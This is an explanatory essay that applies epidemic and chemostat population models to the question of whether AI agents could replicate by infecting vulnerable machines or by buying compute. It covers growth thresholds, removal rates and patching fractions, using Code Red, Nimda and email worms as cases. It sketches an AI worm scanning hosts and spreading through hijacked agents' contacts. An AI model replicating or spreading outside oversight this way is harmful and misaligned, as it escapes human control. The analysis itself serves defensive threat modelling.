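# Infection and Purchase as Models of How AI Agents Replicate

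## How self-copying populations grow or die out

Self-replicating software makes working copies of itself, each able to make more. Computer worms, which spread from machine to machine through security flaws, have done this for decades. Researchers now ask whether AI agents could do it too. These agents are programs built around a language model that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

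Every new copy needs a computer to run on. The program can get one either by breaking into someone else's machine or by paying for computing time with money it has earned. Biologists model the matching cases in nature separately, using epidemic models for germs that pass between hosts and resource models for organisms that live on a supply of food. Both kinds of model start from a count of births and losses.

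### What counts as a copy

The general word for a thing that multiplies by copying is *replicator*. Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist who introduced the term, defined it in 1982 as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". By this definition, a page on a photocopier is a replicator, even though the sheets that come out never copy anything themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) also describes a stricter account by Sterelny, Smith and Dickison, who required that the copies produce further copies. The stricter account is more useful for software, because a program that installs ten copies of itself, none of which can install anything, grows in number only once. From here on, a replicator is anything that makes working copies of itself which can make copies in turn.

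Copies of an AI agent are harder to count than animals because a running program leaves behind files, processes, rented servers and login sessions, and each of these gives a different total. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) propose counting "units". A unit is an active AI system that takes part in the population and can contribute to later attempts to add units. Machines, processes and calls to a model over the network do not count as units. Copying a model's weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up the model) onto a new server adds a unit only if it results in an additional working system. A controller and its subagents count as one unit when they act as one system.

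Suppose an agent copies its weights to five servers and gets a working system going on two of them, one of which then starts eight subagents. The population is now three, the original agent and the two working copies, even though there are six sets of weights and at least eleven agents and subagents running.

Crawley and Tanaka point to two precedents for the rule. Models of botnets (networks of hijacked machines under common control) separate a compromised machine from one that has actually joined the network, and laboratory tests of replication ask whether a new system can repeat the replication task. An inflated count distorts an estimate of danger because it divides the same number of births among more supposed parents, which makes each parent look less fertile than it is.

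A *copy* here is one running instance that can start more instances. The term is slightly loose because Crawley and Tanaka also include recruits, which are AI systems that were already running and can join the population without being duplicates of anything in it. This doesn't change the arithmetic, as long as the recruits can add others.

### Births minus losses

Let each copy found *b* new copies per day on average. Let δ, the removal rate, be the fraction of copies lost per day through cleanup, takedown or failure. The per-copy growth rate is then

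g = b − δ

and the population grows when g is above zero. If both rates hold steady, a population that starts with N(0) copies has an average size of N(0)e^(gt) after *t* days. Mathematicians call the random version of this a birth-and-death process. Novozhilov, Karev and Koonin, in *Biological applications of the theory of birth-and-death processes*, trace the simplest cases to Yule, Feller and Kendall, and apply the same mathematics to species, genes and tumours. Nothing in it refers to infection, or to money.

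The reproduction number, R0, gives another way to state the same condition. It is the average number of new copies one copy founds in its lifetime while hosts or resources are still plentiful. A copy that faces a removal rate δ lasts 1/δ days on average and founds *b* copies per day, so R0 = *b*/δ. R0 exceeds one exactly when *b* − δ exceeds zero. Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, shows this equivalence for the standard epidemic model, where *b* is the transmission rate and δ is the recovery rate.

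Take b = 0.3 per day and start with 100 copies. Only the removal rate changes from row to row.

| Removal rate δ (per day) | Growth rate g (per day) | R0 | Average number of copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | about 2,000 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.75 | about 5 |

If defenders remove a fifth of the copies every day, the population doubles each week. If they remove two fifths, it halves each week. At a daily removal rate of 0.3, births equal losses. This rate is a *persistence threshold*, the value of a condition at which births and losses balance. The condition here is the removal rate, but it could be anything that affects births or losses, such as the number of machines with a certain flaw or the daily price of a server.

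Although g and R0 cross their thresholds together, g shows how much time defenders have, while R0 shows how much they must cut births to stop the growth. A population with b = 0.03 and δ = 0.02 has the same R0 as the one in the top row of the table, 1.5, but takes 69 days to double. A population with b = 1.1 and δ = 1.0 doubles every week, like the one in the table, but has an R0 of only 1.1. To stop it, defenders need to cut births by a little over 9 percent, compared with a third for the one in the table. *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time*, which draws on British modelling of COVID-19, likewise concludes that policy needs to use several measures together.

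A delay before reproduction can also slow growth without changing R0. Ma simulates an epidemic with the rates in the top row, 0.3 and 0.2, in which a newly infected person waits one day on average before becoming infectious. R0 stays at 1.5, but the growth rate falls from 0.1 to about 0.078 per day, so the doubling time rises from seven days to nearly nine. An AI agent that must download its weights and configure itself before it can copy again faces a similar delay. Setup time slows the population's growth without changing its threshold for growth, as long as unfinished copies are not at risk of removal. If they are, some never reproduce, and R0 falls as well.

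Steady rates are a simplification that suits only the early phase of growth. Eventually the copies use up the hosts or resources they need, births per copy fall, and growth slows or reverses. The definition of R0 therefore includes the condition "while hosts or resources are still plentiful".

The account also assumes that every new copy has a parent inside the population. In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) considers a case where some do not. Unauthorised agents each leave fewer than one successor on average, so every line of descent dies out, but an authorised population keeps producing new unauthorised agents. If each unauthorised agent leaves an average of 0.75 successors per generation and ten newcomers arrive per generation, the unauthorised population settles at 10/(1 − 0.75) = 40. If the authorised population grows exponentially, the unauthorised population eventually grows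 at the same rate, although its members still fail to replace themselves. Survival alone is therefore poor evidence of self-sustaining replication. For example, malware with an R0 well below one can persist indefinitely if a criminal reinstalls it every morning.

### What limits a birth

In *contact-driven infection*, each new copy requires reaching a vulnerable host and taking it over. A cold spreads through an office this way. The virus needs no money to spread, but it has to reach people who are susceptible. When most of the staff have had the cold and are immune, each sick person meets fewer people who can catch it, and the outbreak fades even if nobody recovers sooner. Computer worms follow the same pattern, with unpatched machines as the susceptible hosts.

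A chain of bakeries grows differently. It opens another shop when the existing ones have saved enough for the lease and the ovens. Even if the town has a thousand empty premises, the chain will not expand if its shops barely cover their rent. Software that rents its own servers would grow in the same way, through *resource-purchased reproduction*, in which existing copies earn the money or computing time needed for each new copy. Cadotte describes a corporate version, where organisations have an incentive to deploy more agents when they expect an agent's contribution to exceed its cost. In that case the organisation pays, whereas an agent that funded its own copies would have to meet a similar condition from its own earnings.

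Whether contact or payment limits births determines which quantity someone has to push below a threshold to end the population. When contact limits births, that quantity is the number of vulnerable hosts. *Disease effects on reproduction can cause population cycles in seasonal environments* uses the simplest form of this rule in its disease model. Secondary infections per infected individual are proportional to the density of susceptible individuals, so there is a density at which each infection just replaces itself, and below it the number of infected falls. When payment limits births, the quantity is what a copy has left after its running costs. Ecologists have a counterpart for organisms that live on a supplied resource, the break-even level R*, which is different from R0 despite the similar notation.

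Removing copies works in either case, because the removal rate δ affects growth no matter what limits births. The other remedies work in only one case. Patching every computer in the world would not stop an agent that rents its servers with valid payment details, and freezing bank accounts would not stop a worm that pays for nothing. Some programs might both steal and rent machines. Births by the two routes then add up, so closing one route ends the population only if the other, on its own, cannot replace copies as fast as they are lost.

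### Averages and chance

All of these thresholds concern average growth, which is a good guide for a hundred thousand copies but a poor one for three, since a short run of bad luck can remove all three. *Mathematical epidemiology* treats this as a serious shortcoming of the classical epidemic equations at the start of an outbreak, when few people are infected and each transmission depends on chance.

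The chance of dying out is easy to work out for the simple birth-and-death process. Let *p* be the probability that the whole line of a single founder eventually disappears. The next event in the founder's life is either its removal, with probability δ/(b + δ), or a birth, with probability b/(b + δ). After a birth there are two copies, and both of their lines must disappear, which has probability p². Hence

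p = δ/(b + δ) + [b/(b + δ)] p²

This equation has two solutions, p = 1 and p = δ/b. If births exceed losses, the probability of extinction is δ/b, or 1/R0, a result that *Emergence failure of early epidemics* credits to Kendall. Otherwise extinction is certain, even at the exact threshold, where each member leaves one offspring on average. Novozhilov and colleagues use this case to warn against equations for averages, in which the population stays constant even though it always dies out in the random process.

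With an R0 of 1.5, a single founder's line dies out two times out of three, usually early. Using the rates in the table's top row, the formulas in *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) give a 50 percent chance that the line is gone within a week and 65.5 percent within 30 days, against 66.7 percent over all time. The average size on day 30 is 20 copies, but that counts extinct lines as zero, and the surviving third average about 58. So if one escaped copy vanishes within days, this is weak evidence that its R0 was below one, because a line with an R0 above one would often vanish that early too.

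More founders make an outbreak much more likely to take off. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020) gives the standard estimate that an outbreak with R0 above one takes off with probability 1 − (1/R0)^n, where *n* is the number of individuals infected at the start. For an R0 of 1.5, that is 33 percent with one founder and 98 percent with ten. In the paper's model population of 1,000, with an R0 of 2 and one initial case, virtually every outbreak either stayed small, infecting at most 20 individuals, or grew to infect between 700 and 860.

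This kind of failure happens by chance, unlike failure below the critical size in Crawley and Tanaka's own growth model, where small groups of agents shrink on average because they are worse at adding members.

The estimate for several founders assumes that each founder's line survives or dies out independently of the others. This is roughly true of colds in ten different households, but not of ten copies of an agent on one cloud account. If the provider closes the account, all ten copies are lost together, so ten founders give little more protection than one. Cadotte makes a related point about shocks to reproduction. Even when shocks are equally likely in every generation, the chance that the population reaches a given size by a deadline can depend on whether they persist from one generation to the next or alternate. Because one patch or one revoked password can remove many copies of a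 program together, the averages may be a poor guide for software even when the population is large.

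## Infection by contact with vulnerable hosts

A worm's birth rate *b* falls as it runs out of machines to infect, and epidemic models describe this decline. A worm that picks internet addresses at random is the easiest to model because its success rate can be calculated by counting addresses.

### How often a random probe succeeds

Under IPv4, the older internet addressing scheme, an address is a number of 32 binary digits, which allows 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, addresses. Suppose V of them belong to vulnerable hosts, the machines that the worm can take over and hasn't yet. A random probe then succeeds with probability V/2^32, and a copy that sends *s* probes per second founds new copies at an average rate of

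b = sV/2^32 per second

Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, spread this way. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) note in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* that anyone watching the outbreak could collect the addresses of more than 300,000 vulnerable servers, because the infected ones were probing everybody else. With V = 360,000 vulnerable servers and s = 6 probes per second from each copy, about one probe in 12,000 finds a vulnerable server, so each copy makes 0.0005 new copies per second, or 1.8 per hour. The scan rate is illustrative, but the result matches the rate that Staniford and colleagues estimated from the real outbreak.

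They also simulated a worm that sent 10 probes per second in a population of 300,000 vulnerable machines. The formula gives 2.5 infections per hour for that worm, and a rate of 2.6 fitted the simulated curve. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that real worms behave so simply.

### Infection without cure

In the simplest epidemic model, SI (susceptible–infected), an infected machine stays infected. Let H be the number of machines with the flaw and I the number infected, so that V = H − I. Let β = s/2^32 be the rate at which one infected machine hits one particular address. Each infected machine founds βV copies per unit of time, so

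dI/dt = βVI

At first V is close to H and growth is exponential. As the worm spreads, more of its probes hit machines it has already infected. The number of infected hosts therefore follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which levels off when the worm has infected every host.

The worm in the illustration starts from one infected machine and takes about five hours to reach its first 10,000 hosts, then three more to reach 324,000, or 90 percent of the vulnerable hosts. An attacker can skip most of the slow start by collecting a list of likely targets in advance. Staniford and colleagues simulated a worm that started with a list of 10,000 targets, sent 100 probes per second and was designed to avoid duplicate scans. It infected almost all of its 300,000 potential hosts in about 15 minutes.

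The SI model fits Code Red's first day well. Staniford and colleagues fitted the logistic curve to hourly counts of probes arriving at the Chemical Abstracts Service. The number of copies stopped rising a few hours before the worm's built-in switch-off at midnight, as expected if it were running out of vulnerable hosts. With the numbers above, the model predicts a peak of about 2,700 new infections per minute, and the measured peak was over 2,000.

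An earlier version of the worm shows how much its spread depended on random contact. It used the same flaw in the same servers, but a bug started every copy's random number generator from the same point. All the copies tried the same sequences of addresses, so new copies added almost nothing to the search. Infections grew linearly, and the worm never took over many machines.

### Cure and reinfection

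With no removals, the SI model has no threshold, and a worm with only a handful of possible hosts will eventually find them all. A threshold appears once administrators start to clean machines. If they wipe a server and reinstall the same flawed software, the server becomes vulnerable again. This is the SIS model (susceptible–infected–susceptible), in which

dI/dt = βVI − δI

The per-copy growth rate is g = βV − δ, so the worm spreads only while V is above δ/β, the *critical number of hosts*.

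If each infection lasts a day on average, a copy that sends six probes per second sends 518,400 in its lifetime. To replace itself, it needs one of them to succeed, which requires one vulnerable host per 518,400 addresses, or about 8,300 hosts over the whole address space. R0 is the number of vulnerable hosts at the start divided by this critical number, so for 360,000 hosts it is about 43.

| Machines with the flaw | R0 | Early growth | Share infected in the long run (SIS) |
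|---|---|---|---|
| 360,000 | 43 | doubles in 24 minutes | 98% |
| 140,000 | 17 | doubles in about an hour | 94% |
| 20,000 | 2.4 | doubles in 12 hours | 59% |
| 8,300 | 1 | none | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | halves in 42 hours | 0 |

The last column gives the *endemic level*, the share of machines infected once new infections and cures balance. They balance when V has fallen to the critical number, so the infected share is then 1 − (δ/β)/H, or 1 − 1/R0.

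Of 360,000 hosts, nearly 352,000 are infected at any moment. Administrators clean about that many machines every day, and the worm reinfects just as many. Cleaning ten times faster would lower the endemic level only to 77 percent of hosts. To end the outbreak by cleaning alone, administrators would have to cut the average length of an infection to less than 33 minutes.

IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White applied a model of this kind to computer viruses in 1991. In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), they compared such models with records of virus incidents in a large population of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents. They thought this was partly because many viruses were below the epidemic threshold.

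The basic SIS model does not easily explain the same records, because surprisingly few machines in well-protected businesses were infected. An endemic level of one machine in a thousand would require an R0 of 1.001, and many viruses are unlikely to be that close to the threshold. The viruses also spread more slowly than exponentially, which Kephart and White could explain if people exchanged software mainly within small groups. Random contact across the whole population is a poor assumption for viruses spread by floppy disk, though it is reasonable for Code Red.

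### Cure with immunity

An administrator who patches a server while cleaning it takes it out of the worm's reach for good. The SIR model (susceptible–infected–removed) covers this case. The equation for I is the same as before, but cured machines no longer return to V, which can only fall:

dV/dt = −βVI

The model comes from Kermack and McKendrick's *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (1927). They wanted to know whether an epidemic ends only when it runs out of people to infect, and found that it usually ends sooner. The number of infected people peaks when the susceptible population has fallen to the threshold δ/β. After that, an infected person is more likely to recover or die than to infect someone else, and the epidemic shrinks.

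An epidemic peaks when the number of susceptible people falls to the threshold, but it continues because those who are already ill go on infecting others. Kermack and McKendrick showed that if a population starts slightly above the threshold, the total number infected is about twice the excess. If 9,000 machines have the flaw a worm exploits and the threshold is 8,300, the excess is 700, so the worm infects about 1,400 machines before it dies out and leaves about 7,600 uninfected.

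More generally, the fraction *p* that ever becomes infected satisfies

−ln(1 − p) = R0 × p

when the outbreak starts from very few cases. For an R0 of 2, this gives 80 percent, in line with the large outbreaks that Thompson and colleagues simulated. For an R0 of 1.5 it gives 58 percent. When R0 is 43, practically no host escapes, so the early ending that interested Kermack and McKendrick gives no protection against a worm like Code Red.

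The threshold is also less sharp than Kermack and McKendrick's summary suggests. *Notes on the mathematical theory of epidemics* (1971) disproves the strict form of their theorem, in which an epidemic develops if and only if the initial density exceeds the threshold, and proves a weaker version. Kermack and McKendrick themselves acknowledged that sporadic cases could occur at the threshold without amounting to an epidemic.

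### How many machines to protect

Patching before an outbreak lowers V directly. If administrators protect a fraction *f* of the machines, the worm starts with (1 − f)H vulnerable hosts, and its reproduction number falls to (1 − f)R0. This is below one when

f > 1 − 1/R0

The expression is the same as for the endemic level because both give the number of machines that must be unavailable for V to equal the critical number. Here patches make them unavailable, whereas at the endemic level existing infections do.

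Stopping the illustrative worm would require patching 97.7 percent of the 360,000 machines, or all but 8,300. Real patching in 2001 fell well short of this. When Code Red became active again on 1 August, Staniford and colleagues estimated that each infected server was finding 0.7 others per hour, down from 1.8. Because the code had not changed, they concluded that a little under 40 percent of the vulnerable servers remained unpatched. On the illustrative figures, that leaves 140,000 hosts and an R0 of 17, still far above the threshold of 1 after eleven days of patching.

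The estimate assumes that the birth rate is proportional to V. The number of hosts was calculated from the growth rate, not counted, so the August data illustrate the rule without testing it.

### Contact that does not depend on density

The critical number exists because a random scanner wastes more probes when vulnerable hosts are scarce. Many diseases don't spread this way. A person's number of sexual partners, for example, depends only weakly on how many people live nearby, so a sexually transmitted infection can spread as easily in a small town as in a large city.

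Ecologists call contact that rises with the density of hosts *density-dependent*, and contact that stays the same *frequency-dependent*, because what matters then is the proportion of contacts who are infected or susceptible. McCallum, Barlow and Hone (2001), in *How should pathogen transmission be modelled?*, show what this does to the threshold. Suppose each infected machine makes *m* contacts per day that would cause an infection if the machine at the other end were vulnerable. In a network of T machines, the proportion vulnerable is V/T, so

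g = mV/T − δ

If every machine in the network is vulnerable at the start, V/T is one, and the infection spreads whenever *m* exceeds δ, regardless of the network's size. A worm that spreads in a company with 100,000 computers will also spread in one with 1,000, provided its copies make as many contacts in each. There is no critical number of hosts, but there is still a critical *proportion*, δ/m. Patching therefore works in both cases, and the fraction of hosts that must be protected is still 1 − 1/R0.

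The difference matters when defenders shrink the population instead of protecting it. McCallum and colleagues point out that authorities often cull animals to bring their numbers below a disease's threshold, which must fail if the disease has no threshold. Disconnecting half of all vulnerable servers halves the success rate of a random scanner. It does much less against a worm whose copies make as many contacts as before among the remaining machines.

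It is hard to tell from field data which rule an animal disease follows. McCallum and colleagues describe an experiment that found about the same transmission rate among ten pigs in one pen and forty in a pen four times as large. Because both pens had the same density, the result could not show how transmission changes with density. *Host-pathogen time series data in wildlife support a transmission function* favours a rule between the two extremes. The rule is easier to determine for computer worms, because researchers can often read how a worm chooses targets in its code.

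For a random scanner, the relevant density is the number of hosts per address. On IPv6, the newer scheme with 2^128 addresses, a copy sending six probes per second would need about 5 × 10^24 years, on average, to find one of the same 360,000 hosts. The Morris worm of 1988 faced a milder version of this problem. Staniford and colleagues explain that the internet was then too sparsely populated for random scanning, so the worm took the addresses of new targets from the machines it had infected.

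A worm with a good target list finds vulnerable hosts in fewer probes than one that scans addresses at random. By one estimate, there were 12.6 million web servers on the internet, and a new flaw in Microsoft's server software would affect 26 percent of them. A random scanner would hit a vulnerable server about once in 1,300 probes. A worm with a complete list of web servers would succeed about once in four, regardless of how many empty addresses lay between them.

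### Clusters and contact lists

Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw, mostly searched addresses near the infected machine's own. It chose three eighths of its targets from the same block of 65,536 addresses, half from a larger surrounding range, and an eighth from the whole internet. Staniford and colleagues judged its spread much harder to model, because it depends on how the vulnerable machines are grouped.

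A worm that prefers nearby addresses can spread through a population well below the critical number for random scanning. For a rough calculation, suppose only 5,000 vulnerable machines remain, in 50 blocks of 100 each. If each infected machine sends six probes per second and stays infected for a day, a random scanner has an R0 of 0.6 and dies out. A worm with Code Red II's preferences would at first infect neighbours in its block at about 12 per hour, so it would soon infect the whole block. In a day, the 100 infected machines would together make seven or eight successful long-distance hits, nearly all in other blocks. Each infected block would therefore start infections in several more.

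Email worms are even more selective. They send themselves to the people in a victim's address book, whose addresses are likely to be in use. *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Newman, Forrest and Balthrop, 2002) maps address books at a large computer installation. The network had 16,881 members, and the average address book held 12.45 entries.

Suppose each infected computer mails the worm once to every entry in an address book of that length, and a fraction *q* of recipients open it and become infected. R0 is then 12.45*q*, so the worm keeps spreading only if more than 8 percent of recipients open it. If half of the computers are immune, the threshold is 16 percent. R0 doesn't depend on the size of the installation or on how long each infection lasts, as long as the worm sends its messages before anyone removes it. Cleaning infected computers the next day would therefore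 do nothing to stop the spread.

This calculation treats every address book as average and ignores overlaps between them. Real contact networks have hubs, which receive an infection more often than others and pass it to more machines. To account for hubs, researchers write the network as a table, with a 1 wherever one machine can infect another and a 0 elsewhere, and calculate the table's largest eigenvalue, λ. This number measures how quickly the possible paths of infection multiply with each step. If every machine has ten contacts, λ is 10. If one hub is linked to 10,000 machines that have no other links, the average machine has about two contacts, but λ is 100.

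Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié (2008), in *Thresholds for Virus Spread on Networks*, studied an SIR model in which an infected machine infects each of its contacts at rate β and is removed at rate δ. They showed that outbreaks stay small when δ/β is greater than λ, the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix. Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010), in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, showed that the same eigenvalue determines the threshold for a wide range of epidemic models. With random scanning, any infected machine can reach any vulnerable host, so λ is about H, the number of vulnerable hosts, and infection again spreads when H exceeds δ/β.

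Large hubs can push the threshold very low. APS Physics' *Internet Plagues Spread Rapidly* describes a 2001 model by Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani in which a highly connected internet has no threshold, so even a weakly infectious virus persists. This result assumes an idealised network that can grow without limit. Any real network has a finite λ and therefore some threshold, but it may be so low that ordinary cleaning cannot bring the virus's spread below it. Protecting the hubs first can help more than protecting the same number of machines at random, because it lowers λ faster.

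Some worms combine several of these routes. Nimda, which appeared in September 2001, probed web servers, mailed itself to addresses it found on infected machines, copied itself across shared folders, infected visitors to compromised websites and entered through back doors that other worms had left. An AI worm could also scan for machines and write to the contacts of agents it had taken over. Bringing the number of scannable hosts below 8,300 would not stop it if email alone could keep R0 above one. *Computer Virus Propagation Models*, a review that discusses Nimda, found no existing model that covered worms with more than one route.

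## Growth on a supplied resource

Bacteria can multiply without reaching a new host. They take up nutrients from the liquid around them, grow and divide. In a closed flask, growth stops when the nutrients run out. Microbiologists keep a population growing by using a chemostat, which supplies nutrients continuously.

### A vessel with a constant flow

A chemostat is a stirred vessel. Fresh nutrient solution flows in and liquid flows out at the same steady rate, so the volume stays constant. The outflow carries bacteria with it, and those that remain must reproduce fast enough to replace them.

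According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Chemostat Theory*, the chemostat was developed independently by Jacques Monod in France and by Aaron Novick and Leo Szilard in the United States. Both accounts appeared in 1950. Monod wanted stable, reproducible cultures, while Novick and Szilard wanted to study mutations, according to *Microbial fuel cell compared to a chemostat*.

The *dilution rate* D is the flow rate divided by the volume of the vessel. *Experiments with the Chemostat on Spontaneous Mutations of Bacteria* (Novick and Szilard, 1950) describes a vessel of 20 cubic centimetres. If 10 cubic centimetres flow through it every hour, D is 0.5 per hour. When the bacteria are lost only through the outflow, D is also their removal rate δ.

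Novick and Szilard controlled growth by keeping one nutrient scarce and the others plentiful. They used a strain of *E. coli* that could not make the amino acid tryptophan and had to get it from the liquid. At very low concentrations, growth rose in proportion to the tryptophan supply. It reached half its maximum at about one microgram per litre, or roughly three molecules of tryptophan in a volume the size of a bacterium. Above ten micrograms per litre, adding more tryptophan had no appreciable effect on growth.

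Monod's growth law describes a curve of this shape:

μ(S) = μmax·S/(K + S)

Here S is the concentration of the scarce nutrient, μ(S) is the growth rate at that concentration, and μmax is the growth rate when the nutrient is abundant. K is the concentration at which growth is half of μmax, so an organism with a low K grows well even when there is little of the nutrient. *Competition For Inorganic Substrates Among Chemoorganotrophic And Chemolithotrophic Bacteria* notes that the law is empirical. Biologists use it because it fits measured growth, not because they derived it from cell chemistry.

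### The break-even level

Let N be the number of bacteria per litre, F the concentration of the nutrient in the feed, and Q the amount of nutrient that goes into each new bacterium. Then

dN/dt = [μ(S) − D]N

dS/dt = D(F − S) − Qμ(S)N

The first equation is births minus losses, with μ(S) as the birth rate *b*. The second tracks the nutrient, which enters with the feed and either leaves in the outflow or becomes part of new bacteria.

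The population holds steady when μ(S) = D. Putting Monod's law into this condition gives μmax·S = D(K + S), and solving for S gives

R* = K·D/(μmax − D)

This is the *break-even level*, the lowest concentration at which the bacteria replace their losses. The population can persist only if two conditions hold:

- D must be less than μmax. Otherwise the bacteria leave faster than they can divide even with unlimited food.
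- The feed concentration F must be greater than R*. Otherwise the bacteria cannot replace their losses even before they have used any of the nutrient.

Both conditions hold exactly when D is less than μmax·F/(K + F), the growth rate in undiluted feed. If D is above this limit, the population declines to zero, which microbiologists call *washout*.

Suppose μmax is 1 per hour, K is 0.2 grams per litre and the feed contains 0.5 grams per litre. The limit is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71 per hour.

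| Dilution rate D (per hour) | Break-even level R* (g/L) | R0 | Outcome | Nutrient used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 2.4 | persists | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.4 | persists | 60% |
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 1.02 | persists | 7% |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.89 | washes out | none |
| 1.0 | none | 0.71 | washes out | none |

At a dilution rate of 0.8, the bacteria need 0.8 grams of the resource per litre to grow as fast as they are washed out. The feed has only 0.5, so their number halves about every eight hours. They could persist on a feed with more than 0.8 grams per litre, but at a dilution rate of 1.0 they would die out however rich the feed was.

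Unlike R0, R* is a concentration, and a lower value is better for the organism. In a chemostat, R0 is the growth rate in fresh feed divided by D, and it exceeds one exactly when F exceeds R*.

Close to the limit, small changes in flow have large effects on the population. The bacteria consume whatever the feed contains above the break-even level, so their population is (F − R*)/Q. Raising D from 0.5 to 0.7, a 40 percent increase in flow, cuts the surplus F − R* from 0.3 to 0.033 grams per litre and reduces the population by almost nine tenths.

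A richer feed doesn't change the nutrient concentration in the vessel in the long run. Suppose D is 0.5 and the feed concentration doubles to 1 gram per litre. As Novick and Szilard explain, the concentration in the vessel rises at first, and the bacteria grow faster. As they multiply, they take up more nutrient, and the concentration falls until growth again equals the dilution rate. Here it returns to 0.2 grams per litre, with 2.7 times as many bacteria as before. Similarly, in the SIS model of infection, the number of vulnerable hosts settled at the critical number however many machines had the flaw.

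Novick and Szilard could therefore set the growth rate with a pump and the population size with the concentration of tryptophan in the feed. They measured Q at 2 × 10^−15 grams of tryptophan per bacterium and calculated that a feed with 100 micrograms per litre would support 50 million bacteria per cubic centimetre. Ten times as much tryptophan would support ten times as many bacteria, growing at the same rate.

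*The Continuous Culture of Bacteria* (Herbert, Elsworth and Telling, 1956) used Monod's law to work out the steady states and the washout limit, and compared the theory with cultures of bacteria growing on glycerol. The theory treats washout as the only loss of cells. If cells also die in the vessel, their death rate adds to D in the formula for R*. In the example, a death rate of 0.05 per hour raises the break-even level at D = 0.5 from 0.20 to 0.24 grams per litre.

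### Competition for one resource

After ten days of growth at a dilution rate of 0.5 per hour, Novick and Szilard found that a mutant had replaced their original strain. The mutant grew about five times as fast as its parent at very low concentrations of tryptophan, but they could detect no difference at high concentrations. In Monod's terms, the mutant had the same μmax and about a fifth of the parent's K, so its break-even level was roughly 0.3 micrograms per litre, compared with 1.4 for the parent.

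Such a mutant can replace its parent even when the parent has a large head start. The parent has lowered the tryptophan concentration to 1.4 micrograms per litre, where it grows only as fast as the flow removes it. The mutant still grows faster than that, so it multiplies and lowers the concentration further, and the parent declines. The concentration stops falling at 0.3 micrograms per litre, where the parent's growth rate is less than half the dilution rate.

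The ecologist David Tilman based a theory of competition on this. Under his R* rule, when several species compete for a single resource, the one with the lowest break-even level excludes the rest. *How public can public goods be?* finds that the rule also holds when some of the competitors produce the resource themselves. A microbe that releases a nutrient can still outcompete one that only consumes it, if the producer keeps enough of the nutrient to offset the growth it loses by making it.

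Under this rule, the strain with the highest maximum growth rate can lose. Suppose the bacteria in the table, with a μmax of 1 and a K of 0.2, compete with a second strain that has a μmax of 0.8 and a K of 0.1. At a dilution rate of 0.5, the break-even levels are 0.20 grams per litre for the first strain and 0.17 for the second, so the second wins. At a dilution rate of 0.65, they are 0.37 and 0.43, so the first wins. Each strain could survive alone at either rate. Faster removal changes the winner because it raises the nutrient level at which the strains compete.

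Jost, Drake and colleagues grew two species of bacteria together on glucose in a chemostat, and one displaced the other at every flow rate they tried. This fits the theory, but it would be a stronger test to predict which species would win before growing them together.

Hansen and Hubbell (1980) ran that test in *Single-Nutrient Microbial Competition*. They grew each strain alone, measured its μmax and K for tryptophan, and calculated its break-even level. They then grew the strains in pairs in a chemostat to see whether the strain with the lower break-even level won.

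In the first experiment, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* had a slightly higher maximum growth rate than *E. coli*, 0.91 per hour against 0.81. But its K and its break-even level were both about a hundred times higher, with break-even levels of 22 micrograms per litre for *P. aeruginosa* and 0.24 for *E. coli*. *E. coli* won, as predicted, despite growing more slowly when food was plentiful.

The second experiment used two strains of *E. coli* with the same K and different maximum growth rates. The faster strain had the lower break-even level and won. In the third experiment, Hansen and Hubbell added an antibiotic that slowed the faster strain until the two strains' break-even levels were equal, and both strains survived throughout.

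Together the three experiments are good evidence that the break-even level determines the winner. Neither K nor μmax predicts the winner alone, since K determined the outcome of the first experiment and μmax that of the second. The third also showed that changing the growth rate could turn exclusion into coexistence. However, all three used a single nutrient and a steady flow, as the theory assumes.

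*Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a meta-analysis in which about 75 percent of tests supported Tilman's theory. It also cites a review of 25 studies of phytoplankton (drifting microscopic algae and bacteria that live by photosynthesis), all but two of which strongly supported the theory. Researchers know much less about how well the theory predicts competition in natural communities, where conditions vary.

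Over many generations, the break-even level can fall. In every experiment that Novick and Szilard ran for more than 50 generations at a dilution rate of 0.25 per hour, a faster-growing strain took over at least once. In one that lasted 450 generations, this happened several times. To check that the new strains were better competitors, they mixed equal numbers of bacteria from before and after one of these changes, and the earlier strain's share shrank. They could tell the strains apart because one was resistant to a virus. When they repeated the test with the resistance in the other strain, the earlier strain's share shrank again.

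### Several resources and an uneven supply

Under a strict reading of the R* rule, each lake would have very few species of phytoplankton. Reeves and colleagues (2004) note that only one species survives on a single nutrient in the experiments, but many live together in large bodies of water. They can coexist partly because phytoplankton need more than one resource.

With two scarce resources, the species with the lowest break-even level for nitrogen may not have the lowest one for phosphorus. *The evolution of competitive ability for essential resources* lists three conditions under which two populations can coexist stably on such a pair:

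- Different resources limit the two populations.
- Each population consumes relatively more of the resource that limits it most.
- The environment supplies the two resources in a ratio between the ratios in which the populations consume them, and supplies enough of both.

Under the second condition, each population limits its own growth more than its competitor's. Suppose one alga runs short of nitrogen first and another runs short of phosphorus first. If the nitrogen-limited alga becomes common, it uses up nitrogen, which slows its own growth most. If each alga instead used up mostly the nutrient that limits the other, either could exclude its competitor, and the starting numbers would decide which one did.

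Taylor and colleagues found that competing species in a chemostat with Monod growth can coexist stably only if there are at least as many limiting nutrients as species. Coexistence also depends on the feed concentrations and on how efficiently each species turns nutrient into new cells.

In *An Experimental Model*, Dykhuizen and Davies (1980) tested a two-resource case with *E. coli*. One strain could use both maltose and lactose, while a specialist could use only one. The two coexisted in chemostats that supplied both sugars.

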